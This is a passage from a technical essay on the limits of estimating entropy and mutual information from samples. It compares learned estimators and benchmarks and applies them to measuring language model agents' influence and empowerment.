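The first expression comes from bias and the second from random scatter.

No method can do better, because too few samples can't distinguish some distributions with different entropies. The chance that two samples match is the sum of the squared probabilities, the chance that three match is the sum of the cubes, and so on. Wu and Yang construct two families of distributions that agree on these sums up to a high power but differ in entropy by a fixed amount. With too few samples, both families produce almost the same patterns of repeats, so no estimator can be right about both.

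For 100-token texts over a vocabulary of 50,000, k is 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, and k/log k is about 10⁴⁶⁷. Dividing by log k reduces the number by a factor of about a thousand, which makes no practical difference.

Real text is far from this worst case, but even an evaluator who knew that an agent's texts came from a list of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities would need about 10²⁸ samples. The number of samples required is practical only when the list is short. For example, if every run ends in one of 100 possible states of a refund request, a few thousand runs are enough to estimate the entropy well.

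### No guaranteed rate of improvement

When an agent can write files of any length, there is no k to put into the formula. *Convergence Properties of Functional Estimates for Discrete Distributions* (Antos and Kontoyiannis, 2001) proves that plain counting still converges to the true entropy as the sample grows, but that no rate of convergence can be guaranteed in advance. For any estimator and any schedule on which its error should shrink to zero, however slow, there is a distribution with finite entropy for which the average error exceeds that schedule infinitely often, by arbitrarily large factors.

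The proof relies on rare events that can add a lot of entropy. Suppose one run in a million ends with the agent writing a file of a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. If the file is always the same, it adds almost nothing to the entropy of the outcomes, but if its contents are random, it adds one bit, since a millionth of a million is one. An evaluator who has watched 1,000 runs has almost certainly never seen the file, and so can't tell whether its contents are random. A file a thousand times longer could add 1,000 bits. The construction for mutual information is similar, except that in the rare runs the environment either copies the agent's random file or stores an unrelated one.

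Assumptions about the probabilities of rare outcomes can guarantee a rate of convergence, but that rate can be slow. If the probability of the i-th most common outcome falls like 1/i^1.1, the error of the plug-in estimate shrinks like N^(−1/11), where N is the number of samples, so halving the error takes 2,048 times as many samples.

Samples alone therefore can't rule out an entropy much larger than the data suggest. They also can't rule out a much smaller one, which is a more serious problem for someone who wants to show that a model has a large effect.

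### The limit on guaranteed lower bounds

Suppose an evaluator has a rule that takes N pairs of actions and outcomes and returns a number. The rule comes with a guarantee: whatever the true distribution, the mutual information is at least as large as this number on at least 99% of samples. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that for N ≥ 50 any such rule returns at most

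2 ln N + 5 nats

on at least 96% of samples. This holds for every true distribution, including those with enormous mutual information. In bits, the limit is about 2 log₂ N + 7.2.

The proof constructs an impostor, a distribution with low entropy whose samples look just like those of the real one. With N = 1,000 it goes as follows:

1. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable. A guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is therefore also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy, and it is enough to limit the latter.
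2. Sort the outcomes of the true distribution from most to least probable. The impostor keeps the top 50 million as they are. It replaces all the others with just 50 million outcomes that share the remaining probability equally. It has 100 million outcomes in total, so its entropy is at most log₂ 100,000,000, or 26.6 bits.
3. Under either distribution, each outcome below the top 50 million has a probability of at most one in 50 million. A sample of 1,000 contains about 500,000 pairs, so the chance that any of these rare outcomes appears twice is at most about 1%.
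4. If none of them appears twice, the pattern of repeats has exactly the same probabilities under the true distribution and the impostor.
5. The guarantee must hold for the impostor, so the rule returns at most 26.6 bits on at least 99% of the impostor's samples. Allowing 1% for repeats under each distribution, it also returns at most 26.6 bits on about 97% of samples from the true one.

For other sample sizes, 50N² takes the place of 50 million, and the N² produces the term 2 ln N.

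The argument so far covers rules that use only the pattern of repeats, but a rule might also use the content of the texts. We can extend the argument to such rules by drawing 50 million outcomes at random from the true distribution and having the impostor sample from these draws with equal probability. Unless the same draw is picked twice, the impostor's 1,000 samples are ordinary samples from the true distribution, so examining their content can't reveal the impostor.

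Ordinary software can produce output that looks more random than it is. A language model usually chooses its tokens with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers. If every run uses the same prompt and a fresh 32-bit seed, the model can produce at most 2³² (about 4.3 billion) different texts. The entropy of its output is then at most 32 bits, however long and varied the texts are. An evaluator would need about 77,000 texts for an even chance of seeing a repeat, so a rule that certified 100 bits from 10,000 varied texts would be wrong about this program.

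Solving the formula for N gives the smallest number of samples that could certify a given value. The last column applies to KL divergence, which has a stricter limit.

| Value to certify | Samples for mutual information | Default runs for KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 85 | 1 million |
| 40 bits | 86,000 | 1.1 trillion |
| 100 bits | 92 trillion | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

So the theorem is hardly an obstacle at 20 bits, and at 40 bits a large automated evaluation could meet the minimum. Each further 10 bits multiplies the minimum by 32, which puts 100 bits out of reach. Meeting the minimum may not be enough, and 85 samples may well be too few for 20 bits in practice. For entropy, at least, the limit is of the right order. If 1,000 samples contain no repeat, an evaluator can guarantee an entropy of about 14 bits, because any distribution with lower entropy would almost certainly have produced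 a repeat.

### Divergence and optimization power

The stricter limit applies to measuring how far a model moves the world from its default. McAllester and Stratos assume that the evaluator knows P, the outcome distribution with the model acting, and needs samples only to learn about Q, the default distribution. Even with this advantage, a guaranteed lower bound on the divergence D(P‖Q) almost never exceeds log₂ N bits, where N is the number of samples from Q.

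The proof uses a second default distribution, Q′, that behaves like P once in N runs on average and like Q the rest of the time. Q′ gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it, so the divergence of P from Q′ is at most log₂ N. The chance that N runs from Q′ include none of the P-like ones is at least a quarter, and in that case the data are distributed exactly as if they came from Q. A rule that certifies too large a value for Q′ at most 1% of the time can therefore certify more than log₂ N on at most 4% of samples from Q. For example, an evaluator who has watched 1,000 default runs can't rule out that one default run in a thousand would end as the model's runs do.

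Optimization power has the same difficulty. If none of N default runs does as well as the model, the evaluator can conclude with 99% confidence that a default run has less than about a 4.6/N chance of doing so. With 1,000 runs, the evaluator can certify 7.8 bits. Certifying 20 bits would take 4.8 million default runs with no successes.

### Three hard distributions

A July 2026 benchmark suggests that these limits also arise with distributions that weren't contrived to produce them. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues tested nearest-neighbor and neural estimators on distributions with known mutual information. When the true value was high, the estimates leveled off below it, even for very simple distributions. The paper gives three examples to explain why.

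In one of them, X is a random number between 0 and 1, and Y is the number of the bin it falls into, out of n equal bins. Y is a function of X, so the mutual information is the entropy of Y, or log n. For 20 bits, n is about a million. Seeing every bin takes at least n samples, and Foresti and colleagues infer from this that no assumption-free estimate can exceed log N, where N is the number of samples. That inference is too strong, because an estimator doesn't have to see every outcome, as the k/log k results show. For example, 1,000 samples without a repeat support an entropy of 14 bits, while log₂ N is only about 10. But the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the information, which is the main point of the example.

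Another example uses two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ. Their mutual information in nats is

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

When ρ is close to 1, this formula greatly magnifies small errors in ρ. With ρ = 0.999999, the information is 6.56 nats, or 9.5 bits. An error of one millionth, which Foresti and colleagues treat as roughly the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, can lower the result to 6.2 nats or raise it to infinity. The estimates in their experiments leveled off near 6.56 nats.

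This barrier comes from the limited numerical precision of software, not from a shortage of data. The sampling error in ρ is about (1 − ρ²)/√N, which shrinks as ρ approaches 1 and cancels the magnification. If the variables are known to be normal and the software carries enough digits, 10,000 samples are enough to estimate the information to within about 0.01 nats, however large it is. This accuracy depends on the normality assumption being correct.

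The remaining example is a channel that usually transmits nothing, much like an agent that is nearly always harmless but occasionally does something drastic. Suppose an agent stays idle on 99 runs out of 100, and on the other run sends a random 1,000-bit message, which the environment copies exactly. The mutual information is about 10 bits. It is an average of log-ratios, one for each run, and here the log-ratio is 0.01 bits on an idle run and about 1,007 bits on a run with a message. A sample of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no message. Even if the evaluator could compute every log-ratio exactly, the average over 100 runs would have a standard deviation of 10 bits, as large as the mutual information itself, and reducing that to 1 bit would take 10,000 runs.

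### What the theorems leave open

The limit of 2 ln N + 5 applies to guaranteed lower bounds that assume nothing about the distributions. An evaluator who gives up the guarantee or makes assumptions about the distributions can estimate much larger values.

Small values can still be measured. An evaluator can group outcomes into a few categories, such as "refund granted" and "refund refused", and measure the mutual information between the action and the category. Grouping never increases mutual information, so the result is a lower bound on the full amount if the evaluator fixes the categories before looking at the data. With two categories, this bound can't exceed one bit, but a few hundred runs may be enough to establish most of that bit. Foresti and colleagues found that neural estimators also stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when the true information was low.

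The limit also doesn't apply to upper bounds on entropy. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability to every text. A text's surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, and the predictor's *cross-entropy* is the average surprisal of the texts that occur. This is never less than the texts' entropy. It is an ordinary average, so sample estimates of it converge quickly. If the predictor never gives a token less than one chance in a million, the surprisal of a 100-token text is at most about 2,000 bits. By a bound that McAllester and Stratos state, 10,000 texts are then enough to estimate the cross-entropy to within 32 bits, with 99% confidence. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so this also gives an upper bound on the model's influence through those texts, though a loose one if the texts are varied.

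One good predictor is enough to show that entropy is low (an upper bound), but showing that it is high (a lower bound) requires ruling out every better predictor, including one that knows the seed of the random number generator. McAllester and Stratos compare this to proving that no superintelligent predictor exists.

Knowing the probabilities removes the problem in some cases. If an evaluator gives an agent a new random 40-bit code on each of 100 runs and finds the code in the environment every time, the evaluator can certify about 38 bits, because the evaluator generated the codes and knows they didn't come from a short list.

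The theorem doesn't imply that large estimates are wrong. A method that assumes some structure may give 100 bits when the truth is 100 bits, and McAllester and Stratos themselves propose an estimator without guarantees for such cases. Defenders of the impossibility view can accept this. They argue that the estimate depends on the assumption, which the samples can't confirm. A thousand texts from the impostor look exactly like a thousand texts from the real distribution, so the reason for excluding the impostor has to come from elsewhere, such as an inspection of the code. That argument seems correct, and it is a particular problem for anyone who evaluates a new model with assumptions tested only on older ones.

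### Splitting a long episode into steps

One reply to the theorem is that nobody has to measure 100 bits at once. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the environment gives a yes-or-no response X₁, X₂, … at each. Let A stand for all the agent's actions. The chain rule of information theory splits the total exactly:

I(A; X₁…X₁₀₀) = I(A; X₁) + I(A; X₂ | X₁) + … + I(A; X₁₀₀ | X₁…X₉₉)

No term can be larger than one bit, and values of that size are normally easy to measure.

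The conditions to the right of the bars make these terms hard to estimate. To estimate the term for step 21 by counting, an evaluator has to compare episodes with the same first 20 responses. There are about a million possible histories of 20 responses, and by step 41 there are about a trillion. With 10,000 varied episodes, nearly every history will soon be unique, leaving no episodes to compare. The theorem also implies that no other method can avoid this problem. If evaluators could certify one bit for each of 100 steps, they could add these up to certify 100 bits, which requires at least 92 trillion episodes.

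A natural remedy, assuming that only recent history matters, can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose an agent flips a coin once and repeats the result for 100 steps, while the environment copies it each time. The total is one bit, but an analysis that ignores history counts one bit at every step, for a total of 100. Now suppose the agent's actions are 100 independent coin flips, and from step 51 on the environment records whether each action matches the one 50 steps earlier. The total is 50 bits, but an analysis that includes only the last ten steps of history gives zero. The estimate can also be too high for the seeded language model. If its stated probabilities imply one bit of surprise per token, 100 tokens appear to carry 100 bits, although the seed has only 32.

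The reply works much better when the parts are independent. Foresti and colleagues tested one learned estimator on 64 independent pairs of correlated normal variables, each pair sharing 2 nats of information, and it recovered about 100 of the 128 nats. They explain that the number of samples this method needs grows slowly with the total information only while the information per component stays limited. However, independent pairs have no history to condition on, and the steps of an agent's work are rarely independent.

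Evaluators who control the environment can do better by saving its state in the middle of an episode and rerunning the next step many times. Because every rerun has the same history, they can measure how strongly the next response depends on the next action. The sum of these immediate effects over all steps is a valid lower bound on the total, though it misses delayed effects. For a 100-step episode with yes-or-no actions and responses, an evaluator could run 100,000 single steps instead of 92 trillion episodes. With 1,000 reruns from each of 100 randomly chosen saved states, the standard error of the estimated sum would be at most about 5 bits.

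This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the evaluator can only watch complete, independent episodes. The method requires fresh randomness at every rerun, so it assumes that no hidden seed connects the steps. It is also limited to simulators and other systems that evaluators can restore exactly, which excludes an agent already writing to real customers.

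## The case for learned estimators that assume structure

Developers of learned estimators can accept all of these theorems and still expect good estimates, because they think real data are far simpler than the worst case. An agent that wants a refund may write a 1,000-token email, but the clerk's reply may depend on little more than the amount and how urgent the request sounds. A neural network that finds those two features could measure the email's influence on the reply from a few hundred examples, even though there are too many possible emails to list. Nothing guarantees that the network has found every feature that matters. Developers can reply that empirical science rarely has worst-case guarantees, and that researchers can test an estimator on data for which they know the true answer.

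### Telling true pairs from shuffled ones

Most learned estimators are *variational*. They rely on the fact that mutual information is itself a KL divergence, between the way actions and outcomes really occur together and the way they would occur if they were unrelated. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect pairs of an action a and the outcome x that followed it.
2. Make a second set by shuffling the outcomes among the actions, which destroys any dependence.
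3. Train a network, called the *critic*, to give each pair a score T(a,x) that is high for true pairs and low for shuffled ones.
4. Put the scores into a formula for the mutual information.

The ideal score is the log-ratio ln [p(a,x) / (p(a)p(x))], whose average over true pairs is exactly the mutual information. A trained critic only approximates it, so the formulas include a penalty for scores that are too high. The three best-known formulas, in nats, are

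MINE: I ≥ average of T over true pairs − ln (average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

NWJ: I ≥ average of T over true pairs − average of e^(T−1) over shuffled pairs

InfoNCE: I ≥ average over i of ln [ e^T(aᵢ,xᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(aᵢ,xⱼ) ) ]

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair et al., 2019) derives all three within one framework and gives the first proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound for any critic.

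InfoNCE tests how well a critic can match actions to their outcomes. For each action, the critic gives a positive score to each of K candidate outcomes, one of which is the true outcome. The estimate is the average log of the ratio between the true outcome's score and the mean score of all K candidates, so it rises as the true outcome stands out more clearly. That mean includes the true outcome's score, and the other scores are positive, so the mean is at least 1/K of the true outcome's score. The ratio is therefore at most K and the estimate at most log K, however good the critic is. With 512 candidates, the limit is 6.24 nats, or 9 bits. An estimate of 20 bits would require about a million candidates, and scoring every action in a batch of that size against every candidate would take about a trillion scores.

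The ceiling doesn't matter when the true value is small. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), a physics paper, uses InfoNCE to estimate quantities of at most a few bits. The same ceiling applies to EELMA, which uses InfoNCE to estimate the empowerment of language model agents.

MINE and NWJ have no such ceiling, but their estimates can vary widely from batch to batch. Suppose A is uniform over 1,024 values, X is an exact copy of it, so they share 10 bits, and the critic is perfect. The ratio of probabilities is 1,024 for a matching pair and zero for any other. On average, one shuffled pair in 1,024 matches by chance, so the long-run average ratio over shuffled pairs is 1. But a batch of 100 shuffled pairs has a 91% chance of containing no match. The average is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the MINE estimate is infinite.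 With one match, the estimate is 6.6 bits. NWJ gives 11.4 bits without a match and −3.3 bits with one. InfoNCE with 100 candidates gives about 6.5 bits on nearly every batch, consistently below the true 10 bits.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that this problem is general. Even with a perfect critic, the variance of an NWJ estimate from n shuffled pairs is at least

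(e^I − 1) / n

where I is the true mutual information in nats. MINE obeys the same limit when n is large. The proof is short. The probability ratio r averages 1 over shuffled pairs. Its average square over shuffled pairs equals its plain average over true pairs, because weighting the shuffled pairs by r turns their probabilities into those of the true pairs. That average is at least e^I, since I is the average of ln r. Keeping the standard deviation down to 0.1 nats therefore takes about 100,000 shuffled pairs if the truth is 10 bits, and about 100 million if it is 20.

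In practice, MINE also fails to be a lower bound, as Poole and colleagues point out. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, and MINE subtracts it, so its estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. As a remedy, Song and Ermon proposed SMILE, which caps the scores before averaging them over shuffled pairs. In some of their tests, its variance was almost a hundredth of NWJ's, with similar bias. But capping the largest ratios makes the subtracted term too small, so SMILE can overestimate. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) proposes a modified InfoNCE that behaves like a blend of MINE and NWJ when there are very many candidates, so it may also have their high variance.

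### Subtracting one learned entropy from another

McAllester and Stratos, whose theorem limits guaranteed lower bounds, also suggested a method that can give much larger values but comes without a guarantee. It uses the formula I(A;X) = H(X) − H(X|A). One network learns to predict outcomes without seeing the actions, and another learns to predict them from the actions. The estimate is the first network's cross-entropy minus the second's. If the outcomes are texts, both networks can be language models. Sample averages estimate a cross-entropy well even when it is hundreds of bits, so the number of samples doesn't limit how large the estimate can be.

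Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy it estimates, but the difference between the two cross-entropies is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference between the entropies. Suppose a clerk's replies have an entropy of 900 bits, or 850 for someone who has read the agent's email, so the email and the reply share 50 bits of information. If the first network's cross-entropy is 40 bits too high and the second's is 60 bits too high, the estimate is 940 − 910 = 30 bits. With the errors swapped, it is 960 − 890 = 70 bits. These errors are small relative to the 900 bits of entropy but large relative to the 50 bits being estimated.

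The error would be even larger if the environment saved an exact copy of the 100 tokens from the previous section's seeded language model. This method would then give about 100 bits, but the true value is at most 32.

The method becomes much safer when the evaluator knows one of the entropies, as with the random 40-bit codes from the previous section. The evaluator can train a network to reconstruct each code from the final state of the environment. If the network's cross-entropy on new runs is 3 bits, the code and the environment share at least 37 bits, apart from sampling error. Poole and colleagues credit this bound to Barber and Agakov. The approach works even when the agent has paraphrased or encrypted the code, provided the network can learn to decode it.

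### Comparing two denoisers

*Generative estimators* learn the distributions themselves. MINDE, one of those that Foresti and colleagues describe and test, does so with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Training adds more and more random noise to the data until only noise remains. At each noise level t, a network learns the *score function* s(xₜ), which gives the direction in which a noisy data point would have to move to become more probable. MINDE-C, the conditional version, learns this function for the outcome twice, once without the action and once with the action as an extra input. It then adds up the squared difference over all noise levels:

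I(A;X) ≈ ∫ ½ g(t)² · average of ‖s(xₜ|a) − s(xₜ)‖² dt

Here g(t) sets how fast the noise enters. Suppose X is a coin, recorded as +1 or −1, and A is the choice that fixed it. With hardly any noise, the side is obvious without knowing A, so the two functions agree. With moderate noise, the function that includes A still points toward the right side, while the other points somewhere between the two sides. With overwhelming noise, they agree again. Over all noise levels, the differences add up to exactly 1 bit. If A and X were unrelated, the functions would agree at every level and the integral would be zero.

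This calculation uses neither a batch of K candidates nor an average of exponentials, so it avoids both problems of the variational formulas. But a squared difference can't be negative, so any random disagreement between two imperfectly trained functions adds to the estimate, and with few samples the estimate can be enormous. MINDE can also underestimate, because it has to stop slightly short of zero noise. When two variables depend on each other very closely, the remaining noise can erase much of the information they share.

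### Finding the few dimensions that matter

*Compress-first* methods reduce each variable to a few numbers before comparing the variables. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives the most careful defense of this idea. It starts with a rough count of the cells that data would have to fill. If each variable has 500 components, and the smallest features of the distribution are half as wide as the full range, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells. If the dependence involves only 10 hidden numbers for each variable, there are 2²⁰ cells, or about a million, and a network that exploits the smoothness of the data may need far fewer samples than that.

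Their critic consists of two networks, one that turns the action into k numbers and one that does the same for the outcome. The score is the dot product of the two sets of numbers. Because the networks train together, they tend to keep the information that the action and outcome share.

Abdelaleem and colleagues tested this on 10 pairs of correlated numbers that shared 4 bits in total. They passed the 10 numbers on each side through a fixed random network that turned them into 500. Their procedure with InfoNCE gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples and 3.7 ± 0.1 from 16,384. On the larger sample, KSG gave less than 3 bits, MINDE-C gave 131, and MINDE-J, a version that learns the action and outcome jointly, gave 412. A method that compresses each variable separately gave 1.6 bits, probably because it didn't use the other variable to determine which part to keep.

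The method failed when the data lacked the structure it assumes. When 100 hidden numbers shared the same 4 bits, the estimate recovered only part of the information, even from about 100,000 samples. With 500 hidden numbers, it stayed far below 4 bits. In a simplified model, the number of samples needed just to detect a dependence grows roughly with the square of the number of hidden numbers, divided by the information they carry. Accuracy also depends on the amount of information. At 8 bits, InfoNCE stopped near its ceiling of 7 bits and SMILE overestimated badly, although a version of SMILE that adds noise to the compressed numbers stayed accurate.

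Whether an agent's influence depends on only a few features of its output is mostly a matter of the environment. A refund system that can make only a few decisions responds to few features of an email, but a code repository stores every character the agent commits, so every dimension of the agent's output is relevant. The assumption that few features matter is therefore most plausible where the influence is small.

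The approach also worked on real images. Each example paired two noisy or distorted pictures of the same handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, so they shared only the digit's identity, which is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The estimate from 16,384 pairs was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits.

The result for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, is harder to interpret. If the classes are fully distinct, the pairs share 6.6 bits. When the first stage was a network already trained on many images, the estimate quickly settled at about 4 bits and stopped changing with sample size. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the gap to similarity between classes and treat 4 bits as an upper limit set by the data. I doubt this, because the best image classifiers label well over 90% of CIFAR-100 photographs correctly, so most of the class information must be in the pictures. A first stage that discards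 some of that information would produce the same plateau.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, state their structural assumption as a formula, in which neurons respond independently of one another once the stimulus is fixed. If 10,000 neurons each either fire or stay silent, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, but this assumption leaves only 10,000 firing probabilities to estimate per stimulus. Their method handles recordings of 100 to 10,000 neurons. For a coding agent, the matching assumption would be that each file changes independently of the others, given the agent's actions. That is usually false, since one broken file can make many tests fail, but readers can dispute the assumption because it is explicit.

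*Non-Parametric Mutual Information Estimation with Vine Copulas* (2026) similarly criticizes neural estimators as black boxes that offer little insight into how the variables depend on each other. Its method instead breaks a large dependence into smaller pieces. *MIST* (2025), by contrast, trains a network on many examples with known mutual information so that it can directly estimate mutual information for new data. Its structural assumption is implicit in the choice of training examples. The paper acknowledges that the network has no guarantee of converging to the truth and may fail in unforeseen ways.

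### The July 2026 benchmark

Foresti and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison of these methods. They built two families of tests in which the true mutual information is known. In one, they started with two variables that have a simple dependence and distorted each separately with reversible transformations, which leave the mutual information unchanged. In the other, they chose how to pair real images, for example by pairing pictures of the same digit or pictures whose brightness levels are correlated.

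Foresti and colleagues tested seven estimators: the nearest-neighbor methods KSG and WKL (which estimates entropies from weighted neighbor distances), the variational methods MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, and the two versions of MINDE. On simple distributions with one to three components, where the true mutual information ranged from 0 to 10 nats, most methods did well at low values and all fell short at high ones. From 10,000 samples of correlated normal variables that shared 10 nats, the average errors were between 1.9 and 4.6 nats. They conclude that nearest-neighbor methods beat variational ones in low dimensions, especially when the information is high. One exception is when the normal variables shared 5 nats, where the error was 0.30 nats for both MINE and InfoNCE and 0.83 for KSG.

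The differences were much larger in high dimensions. The table gives the average estimates, in nats, from 100,000 samples of variables with 64 independent components that each shared 2 nats. The correct answer in every row is 128 nats, or 185 bits.

| Distribution | InfoNCE | MINE | NWJ | KSG | WKL | MINDE-C | MINDE-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated normal | 6.2 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 60.7 | 99.6 | 103.1 |
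| Correlated uniform | 6.2 | 9.2 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 50.1 | 30.9 |
| Smoothed uniform | 6.2 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 24.9 | 82.4 | 34.4 |
| Log-gamma-exponential | 6.2 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 138.1 | 71.7 | 287.5 |

InfoNCE's estimate equals the maximum it can give with a batch of 512. The closest estimate in the table, WKL's 138.1, is partly due to luck, because WKL's standard deviation between runs was 19 nats and its other estimates were far too low.

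The first two rows have the same dependence, because the uniform data are the normal data after a reversible change of scale that squeezes every component into the range from 0 to 1. Yet MINDE-C's estimate drops from about 100 nats to 50. Foresti and colleagues attribute the drop to the uniform distribution's abrupt edges, where the score function is hard to learn. A user who reversed the change of scale first would get the 100 back. The right transformation is easy to find in this simple case, but nobody knows the corresponding one for emails or computer logs.

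MINDE's advantage also depends on plentiful data. On correlated four-component normal variables with 8 nats of mutual information, MINDE-C gave 7.8 nats from 100,000 samples and 8.1 from 10,000, but 28.9 from 1,000 and 360 from 100. The variational methods never exceeded 7 nats at any of these sample sizes. An evaluator with only a few hundred runs of an agent could therefore get a figure that is far too high from MINDE and one that is too low from a variational method.

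The image tests compared raw pixels with compressed data. For MNIST, the researchers used 50,000 pairs of uncompressed images with 784 pixels each. Raw pixels were too hard to work with for the color photographs of CIFAR-10, so the researchers first trained a network to turn each photograph into 16 or 512 numbers. The errors below are in nats, for pairs that shared the full class label, which amounts to 2.3 nats of information.

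| Estimator | MNIST, raw pixels | CIFAR-10, 16 numbers | CIFAR-10, 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | timed out | 0.00 | timed out |
| WKL | timed out | 2.30 | timed out |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | timed out | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE-C | 0.51 | 0.12 | unstable |
| MINDE-J | unstable | 6.50 | unstable |

When the MNIST pairs instead shared 5 nats of information through their brightness, the errors grew to 2.3 nats for MINE and 3.5 for NWJ, while MINDE-C was off by 0.9.

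Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators, which might be expected to find the relevant features themselves. The evidence supports this, but the size of the improvement is probably exceptional. An error of 0.00 is possible only if the compressed numbers identify each photograph's class almost perfectly, which means the compressing network had already found the relevant features. An evaluator studying an agent doesn't know in advance which features of its messages matter. A compressor that kept each message's topic but dropped its exact wording would miss any influence that depends on wording.

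Their main finding is that no method is best in every case. Nearest-neighbor methods take little compute and do well in low dimensions. Variational methods can handle many irrelevant dimensions but can't produce large estimates. MINDE can, but it needs a lot of data and smooth distributions. This explains why MINDE did best in the first row of the earlier table but gave 131 bits in the test by Abdelaleem and colleagues, where the true value was 4. In that test, it had to learn the full distribution of 500 numbers from 16,384 samples, although only 10 hidden dimensions mattered.

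These tests provide little evidence about text and no direct evidence about agents. Foresti and colleagues mention earlier benchmarks that pair texts of the same class, but such pairs share only the class label, which carries at most a few bits of information unless there are very many classes. Their own suite contains no agent trajectories, in which each action responds to earlier outcomes and the events that matter may be rare.

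### Checks when the truth is unknown

An evaluator who has no benchmark for agents can make one by planting a known amount of information in real data. For example, the evaluator can sort an agent's messages and the replies to them into 16 equally common topics, then pair messages with replies at random within each topic. If the topics are easy to recognize, the messages and replies in the new pairs share 4 bits. Pairing them at random regardless of topic gives a second set in which they share no information. An estimator that reports 10 bits for the second set, as plain counting would with 1,000 different messages, is useless for these data. To test larger values, the evaluator can plant random codes of known length.

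Another check is to vary the amount of data. Abdelaleem and colleagues split the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and plot the average estimate against γ. If the points lie on a straight line, the researchers extend it to γ = 0, which represents unlimited data. They drop the largest values of γ if the points curve, and report that the estimate is unreliable if no straight stretch beyond γ = 5 remains. This check would immediately show that MINDE-C's figures of 360 and 28.9 nats are unreliable.

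They also need a rule for when to stop training, because a critic that trains too long memorizes its data and the estimate keeps rising. They stop when the estimate on held-out data peaks, but report the estimate on the training data at that point, since the held-out estimate tends to be too low. An evaluator who wants to avoid overestimating could instead report InfoNCE on a third set of data, used neither for training nor for stopping, because on average that estimate never exceeds the true value.

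An estimate can be stable under subsampling and still be wrong. On the four-component normal data, where the true value was 8 nats, NWJ gave 5.72, 5.73 and 5.71 nats as the sample grew from 10,000 to 100,000. In Abdelaleem and colleagues' own results for a spiral-shaped distribution, a small critic met their straight-line criterion but gave 0.69 ± 0.04 nats, when the true value was 1.02. A critic with layers 16 times as wide gave 0.99 ± 0.05. Repeating the estimate with a larger network is therefore another useful check.

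Other checks use rules that mutual information must obey. Song and Ermon proposed three: the estimate should be zero for unrelated variables, it should not rise with further processing of the variables, and it should double when each data point combines two independent examples. For an agent, an evaluator could replace a growing share of the words in the environment's record with random ones, and the estimate should fall steadily to zero. To test doubling, the evaluator could join the records of two unrelated runs.

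The doubling test would have shown that the stable NWJ estimate was wrong. Foresti and colleagues also ran the eight-component version of the same normal data, which is equivalent to two independent copies of the four-component version, so its information is double. NWJ's estimate rose only from 5.71 to 6.13 nats, whereas MINDE-C's rose from 7.81 to 15.66. On the uniform data, going from 32 components to 64 multiplied MINDE-C's estimate by 1.5 instead of 2, a sign that it was missing information. When Song and Ermon applied their tests to images, no estimator passed them all. The variational estimates did not double when the information was high, and a generative estimator gave nonzero information between unrelated images. *MIST* roughly passes the test with unrelated variables but fails the other two.

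An estimator can pass all these checks and still be wrong. If it always found half of the information, its estimates would still be zero for unrelated variables, fall with added noise and double when they should. Planted information can reveal this error only if the planted signal is about as hard to find as the agent's real influence. A topic label is easy to find, so an estimator that detects one could still miss the influence of an agent that changes a single digit in a long file.

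## Language model agents measured by their empowerment

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), the most direct attempt to apply a learned estimator to language model agents. EELMA estimates how much an agent's actions affect what happens later, with the aim of judging its general ability without designing tasks for it. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, and a version from May of that year added customer-service tests and described several cases in which the measure failed.

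### One action and a random look-ahead

EELMA's measure is a form of effective empowerment. It is the mutual information between the agent's current action and a later state, given the current state:

E = average of log₂ [ P(s\* | s, a) / P(s\* | s) ]

Here s is the current state (such as a web page), a is the agent's next action, and s\* is the state a random number of steps later. After each step, the look-ahead continues with probability γ and stops otherwise. With γ = 0.9, it stops after one step 10% of the time and after two steps 9% of the time, and it lasts 10 steps on average.

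Suppose 20% of all look-aheads from a product page end at the checkout, but 60% of those that begin with a click on "Add to cart" end there. A look-ahead that begins with that click and ends at the checkout then counts as log₂(0.6/0.2), or about 1.58 bits, in the average.

Lasting effects raise empowerment much more than brief ones. If an agent has a 50% chance of pressing a button that permanently turns on a light, its empowerment at that moment is 1 bit. If the light goes off after one step, its empowerment is only 0.05 bits, because 90% of look-aheads end after the light is off. Scores well below 1 bit are therefore normal, even for an agent that gets a lot done over a whole run.

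### How the estimate works

EELMA adapts a method that Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed for training AI assistants. It needs only recordings of an agent's runs:

1. For each step, take the text of the current state, the text of the action, and the text of a later state chosen by the random look-ahead.
2. Turn each text into a list of 32 numbers, using a pretrained language embedding model and a small trainable network.
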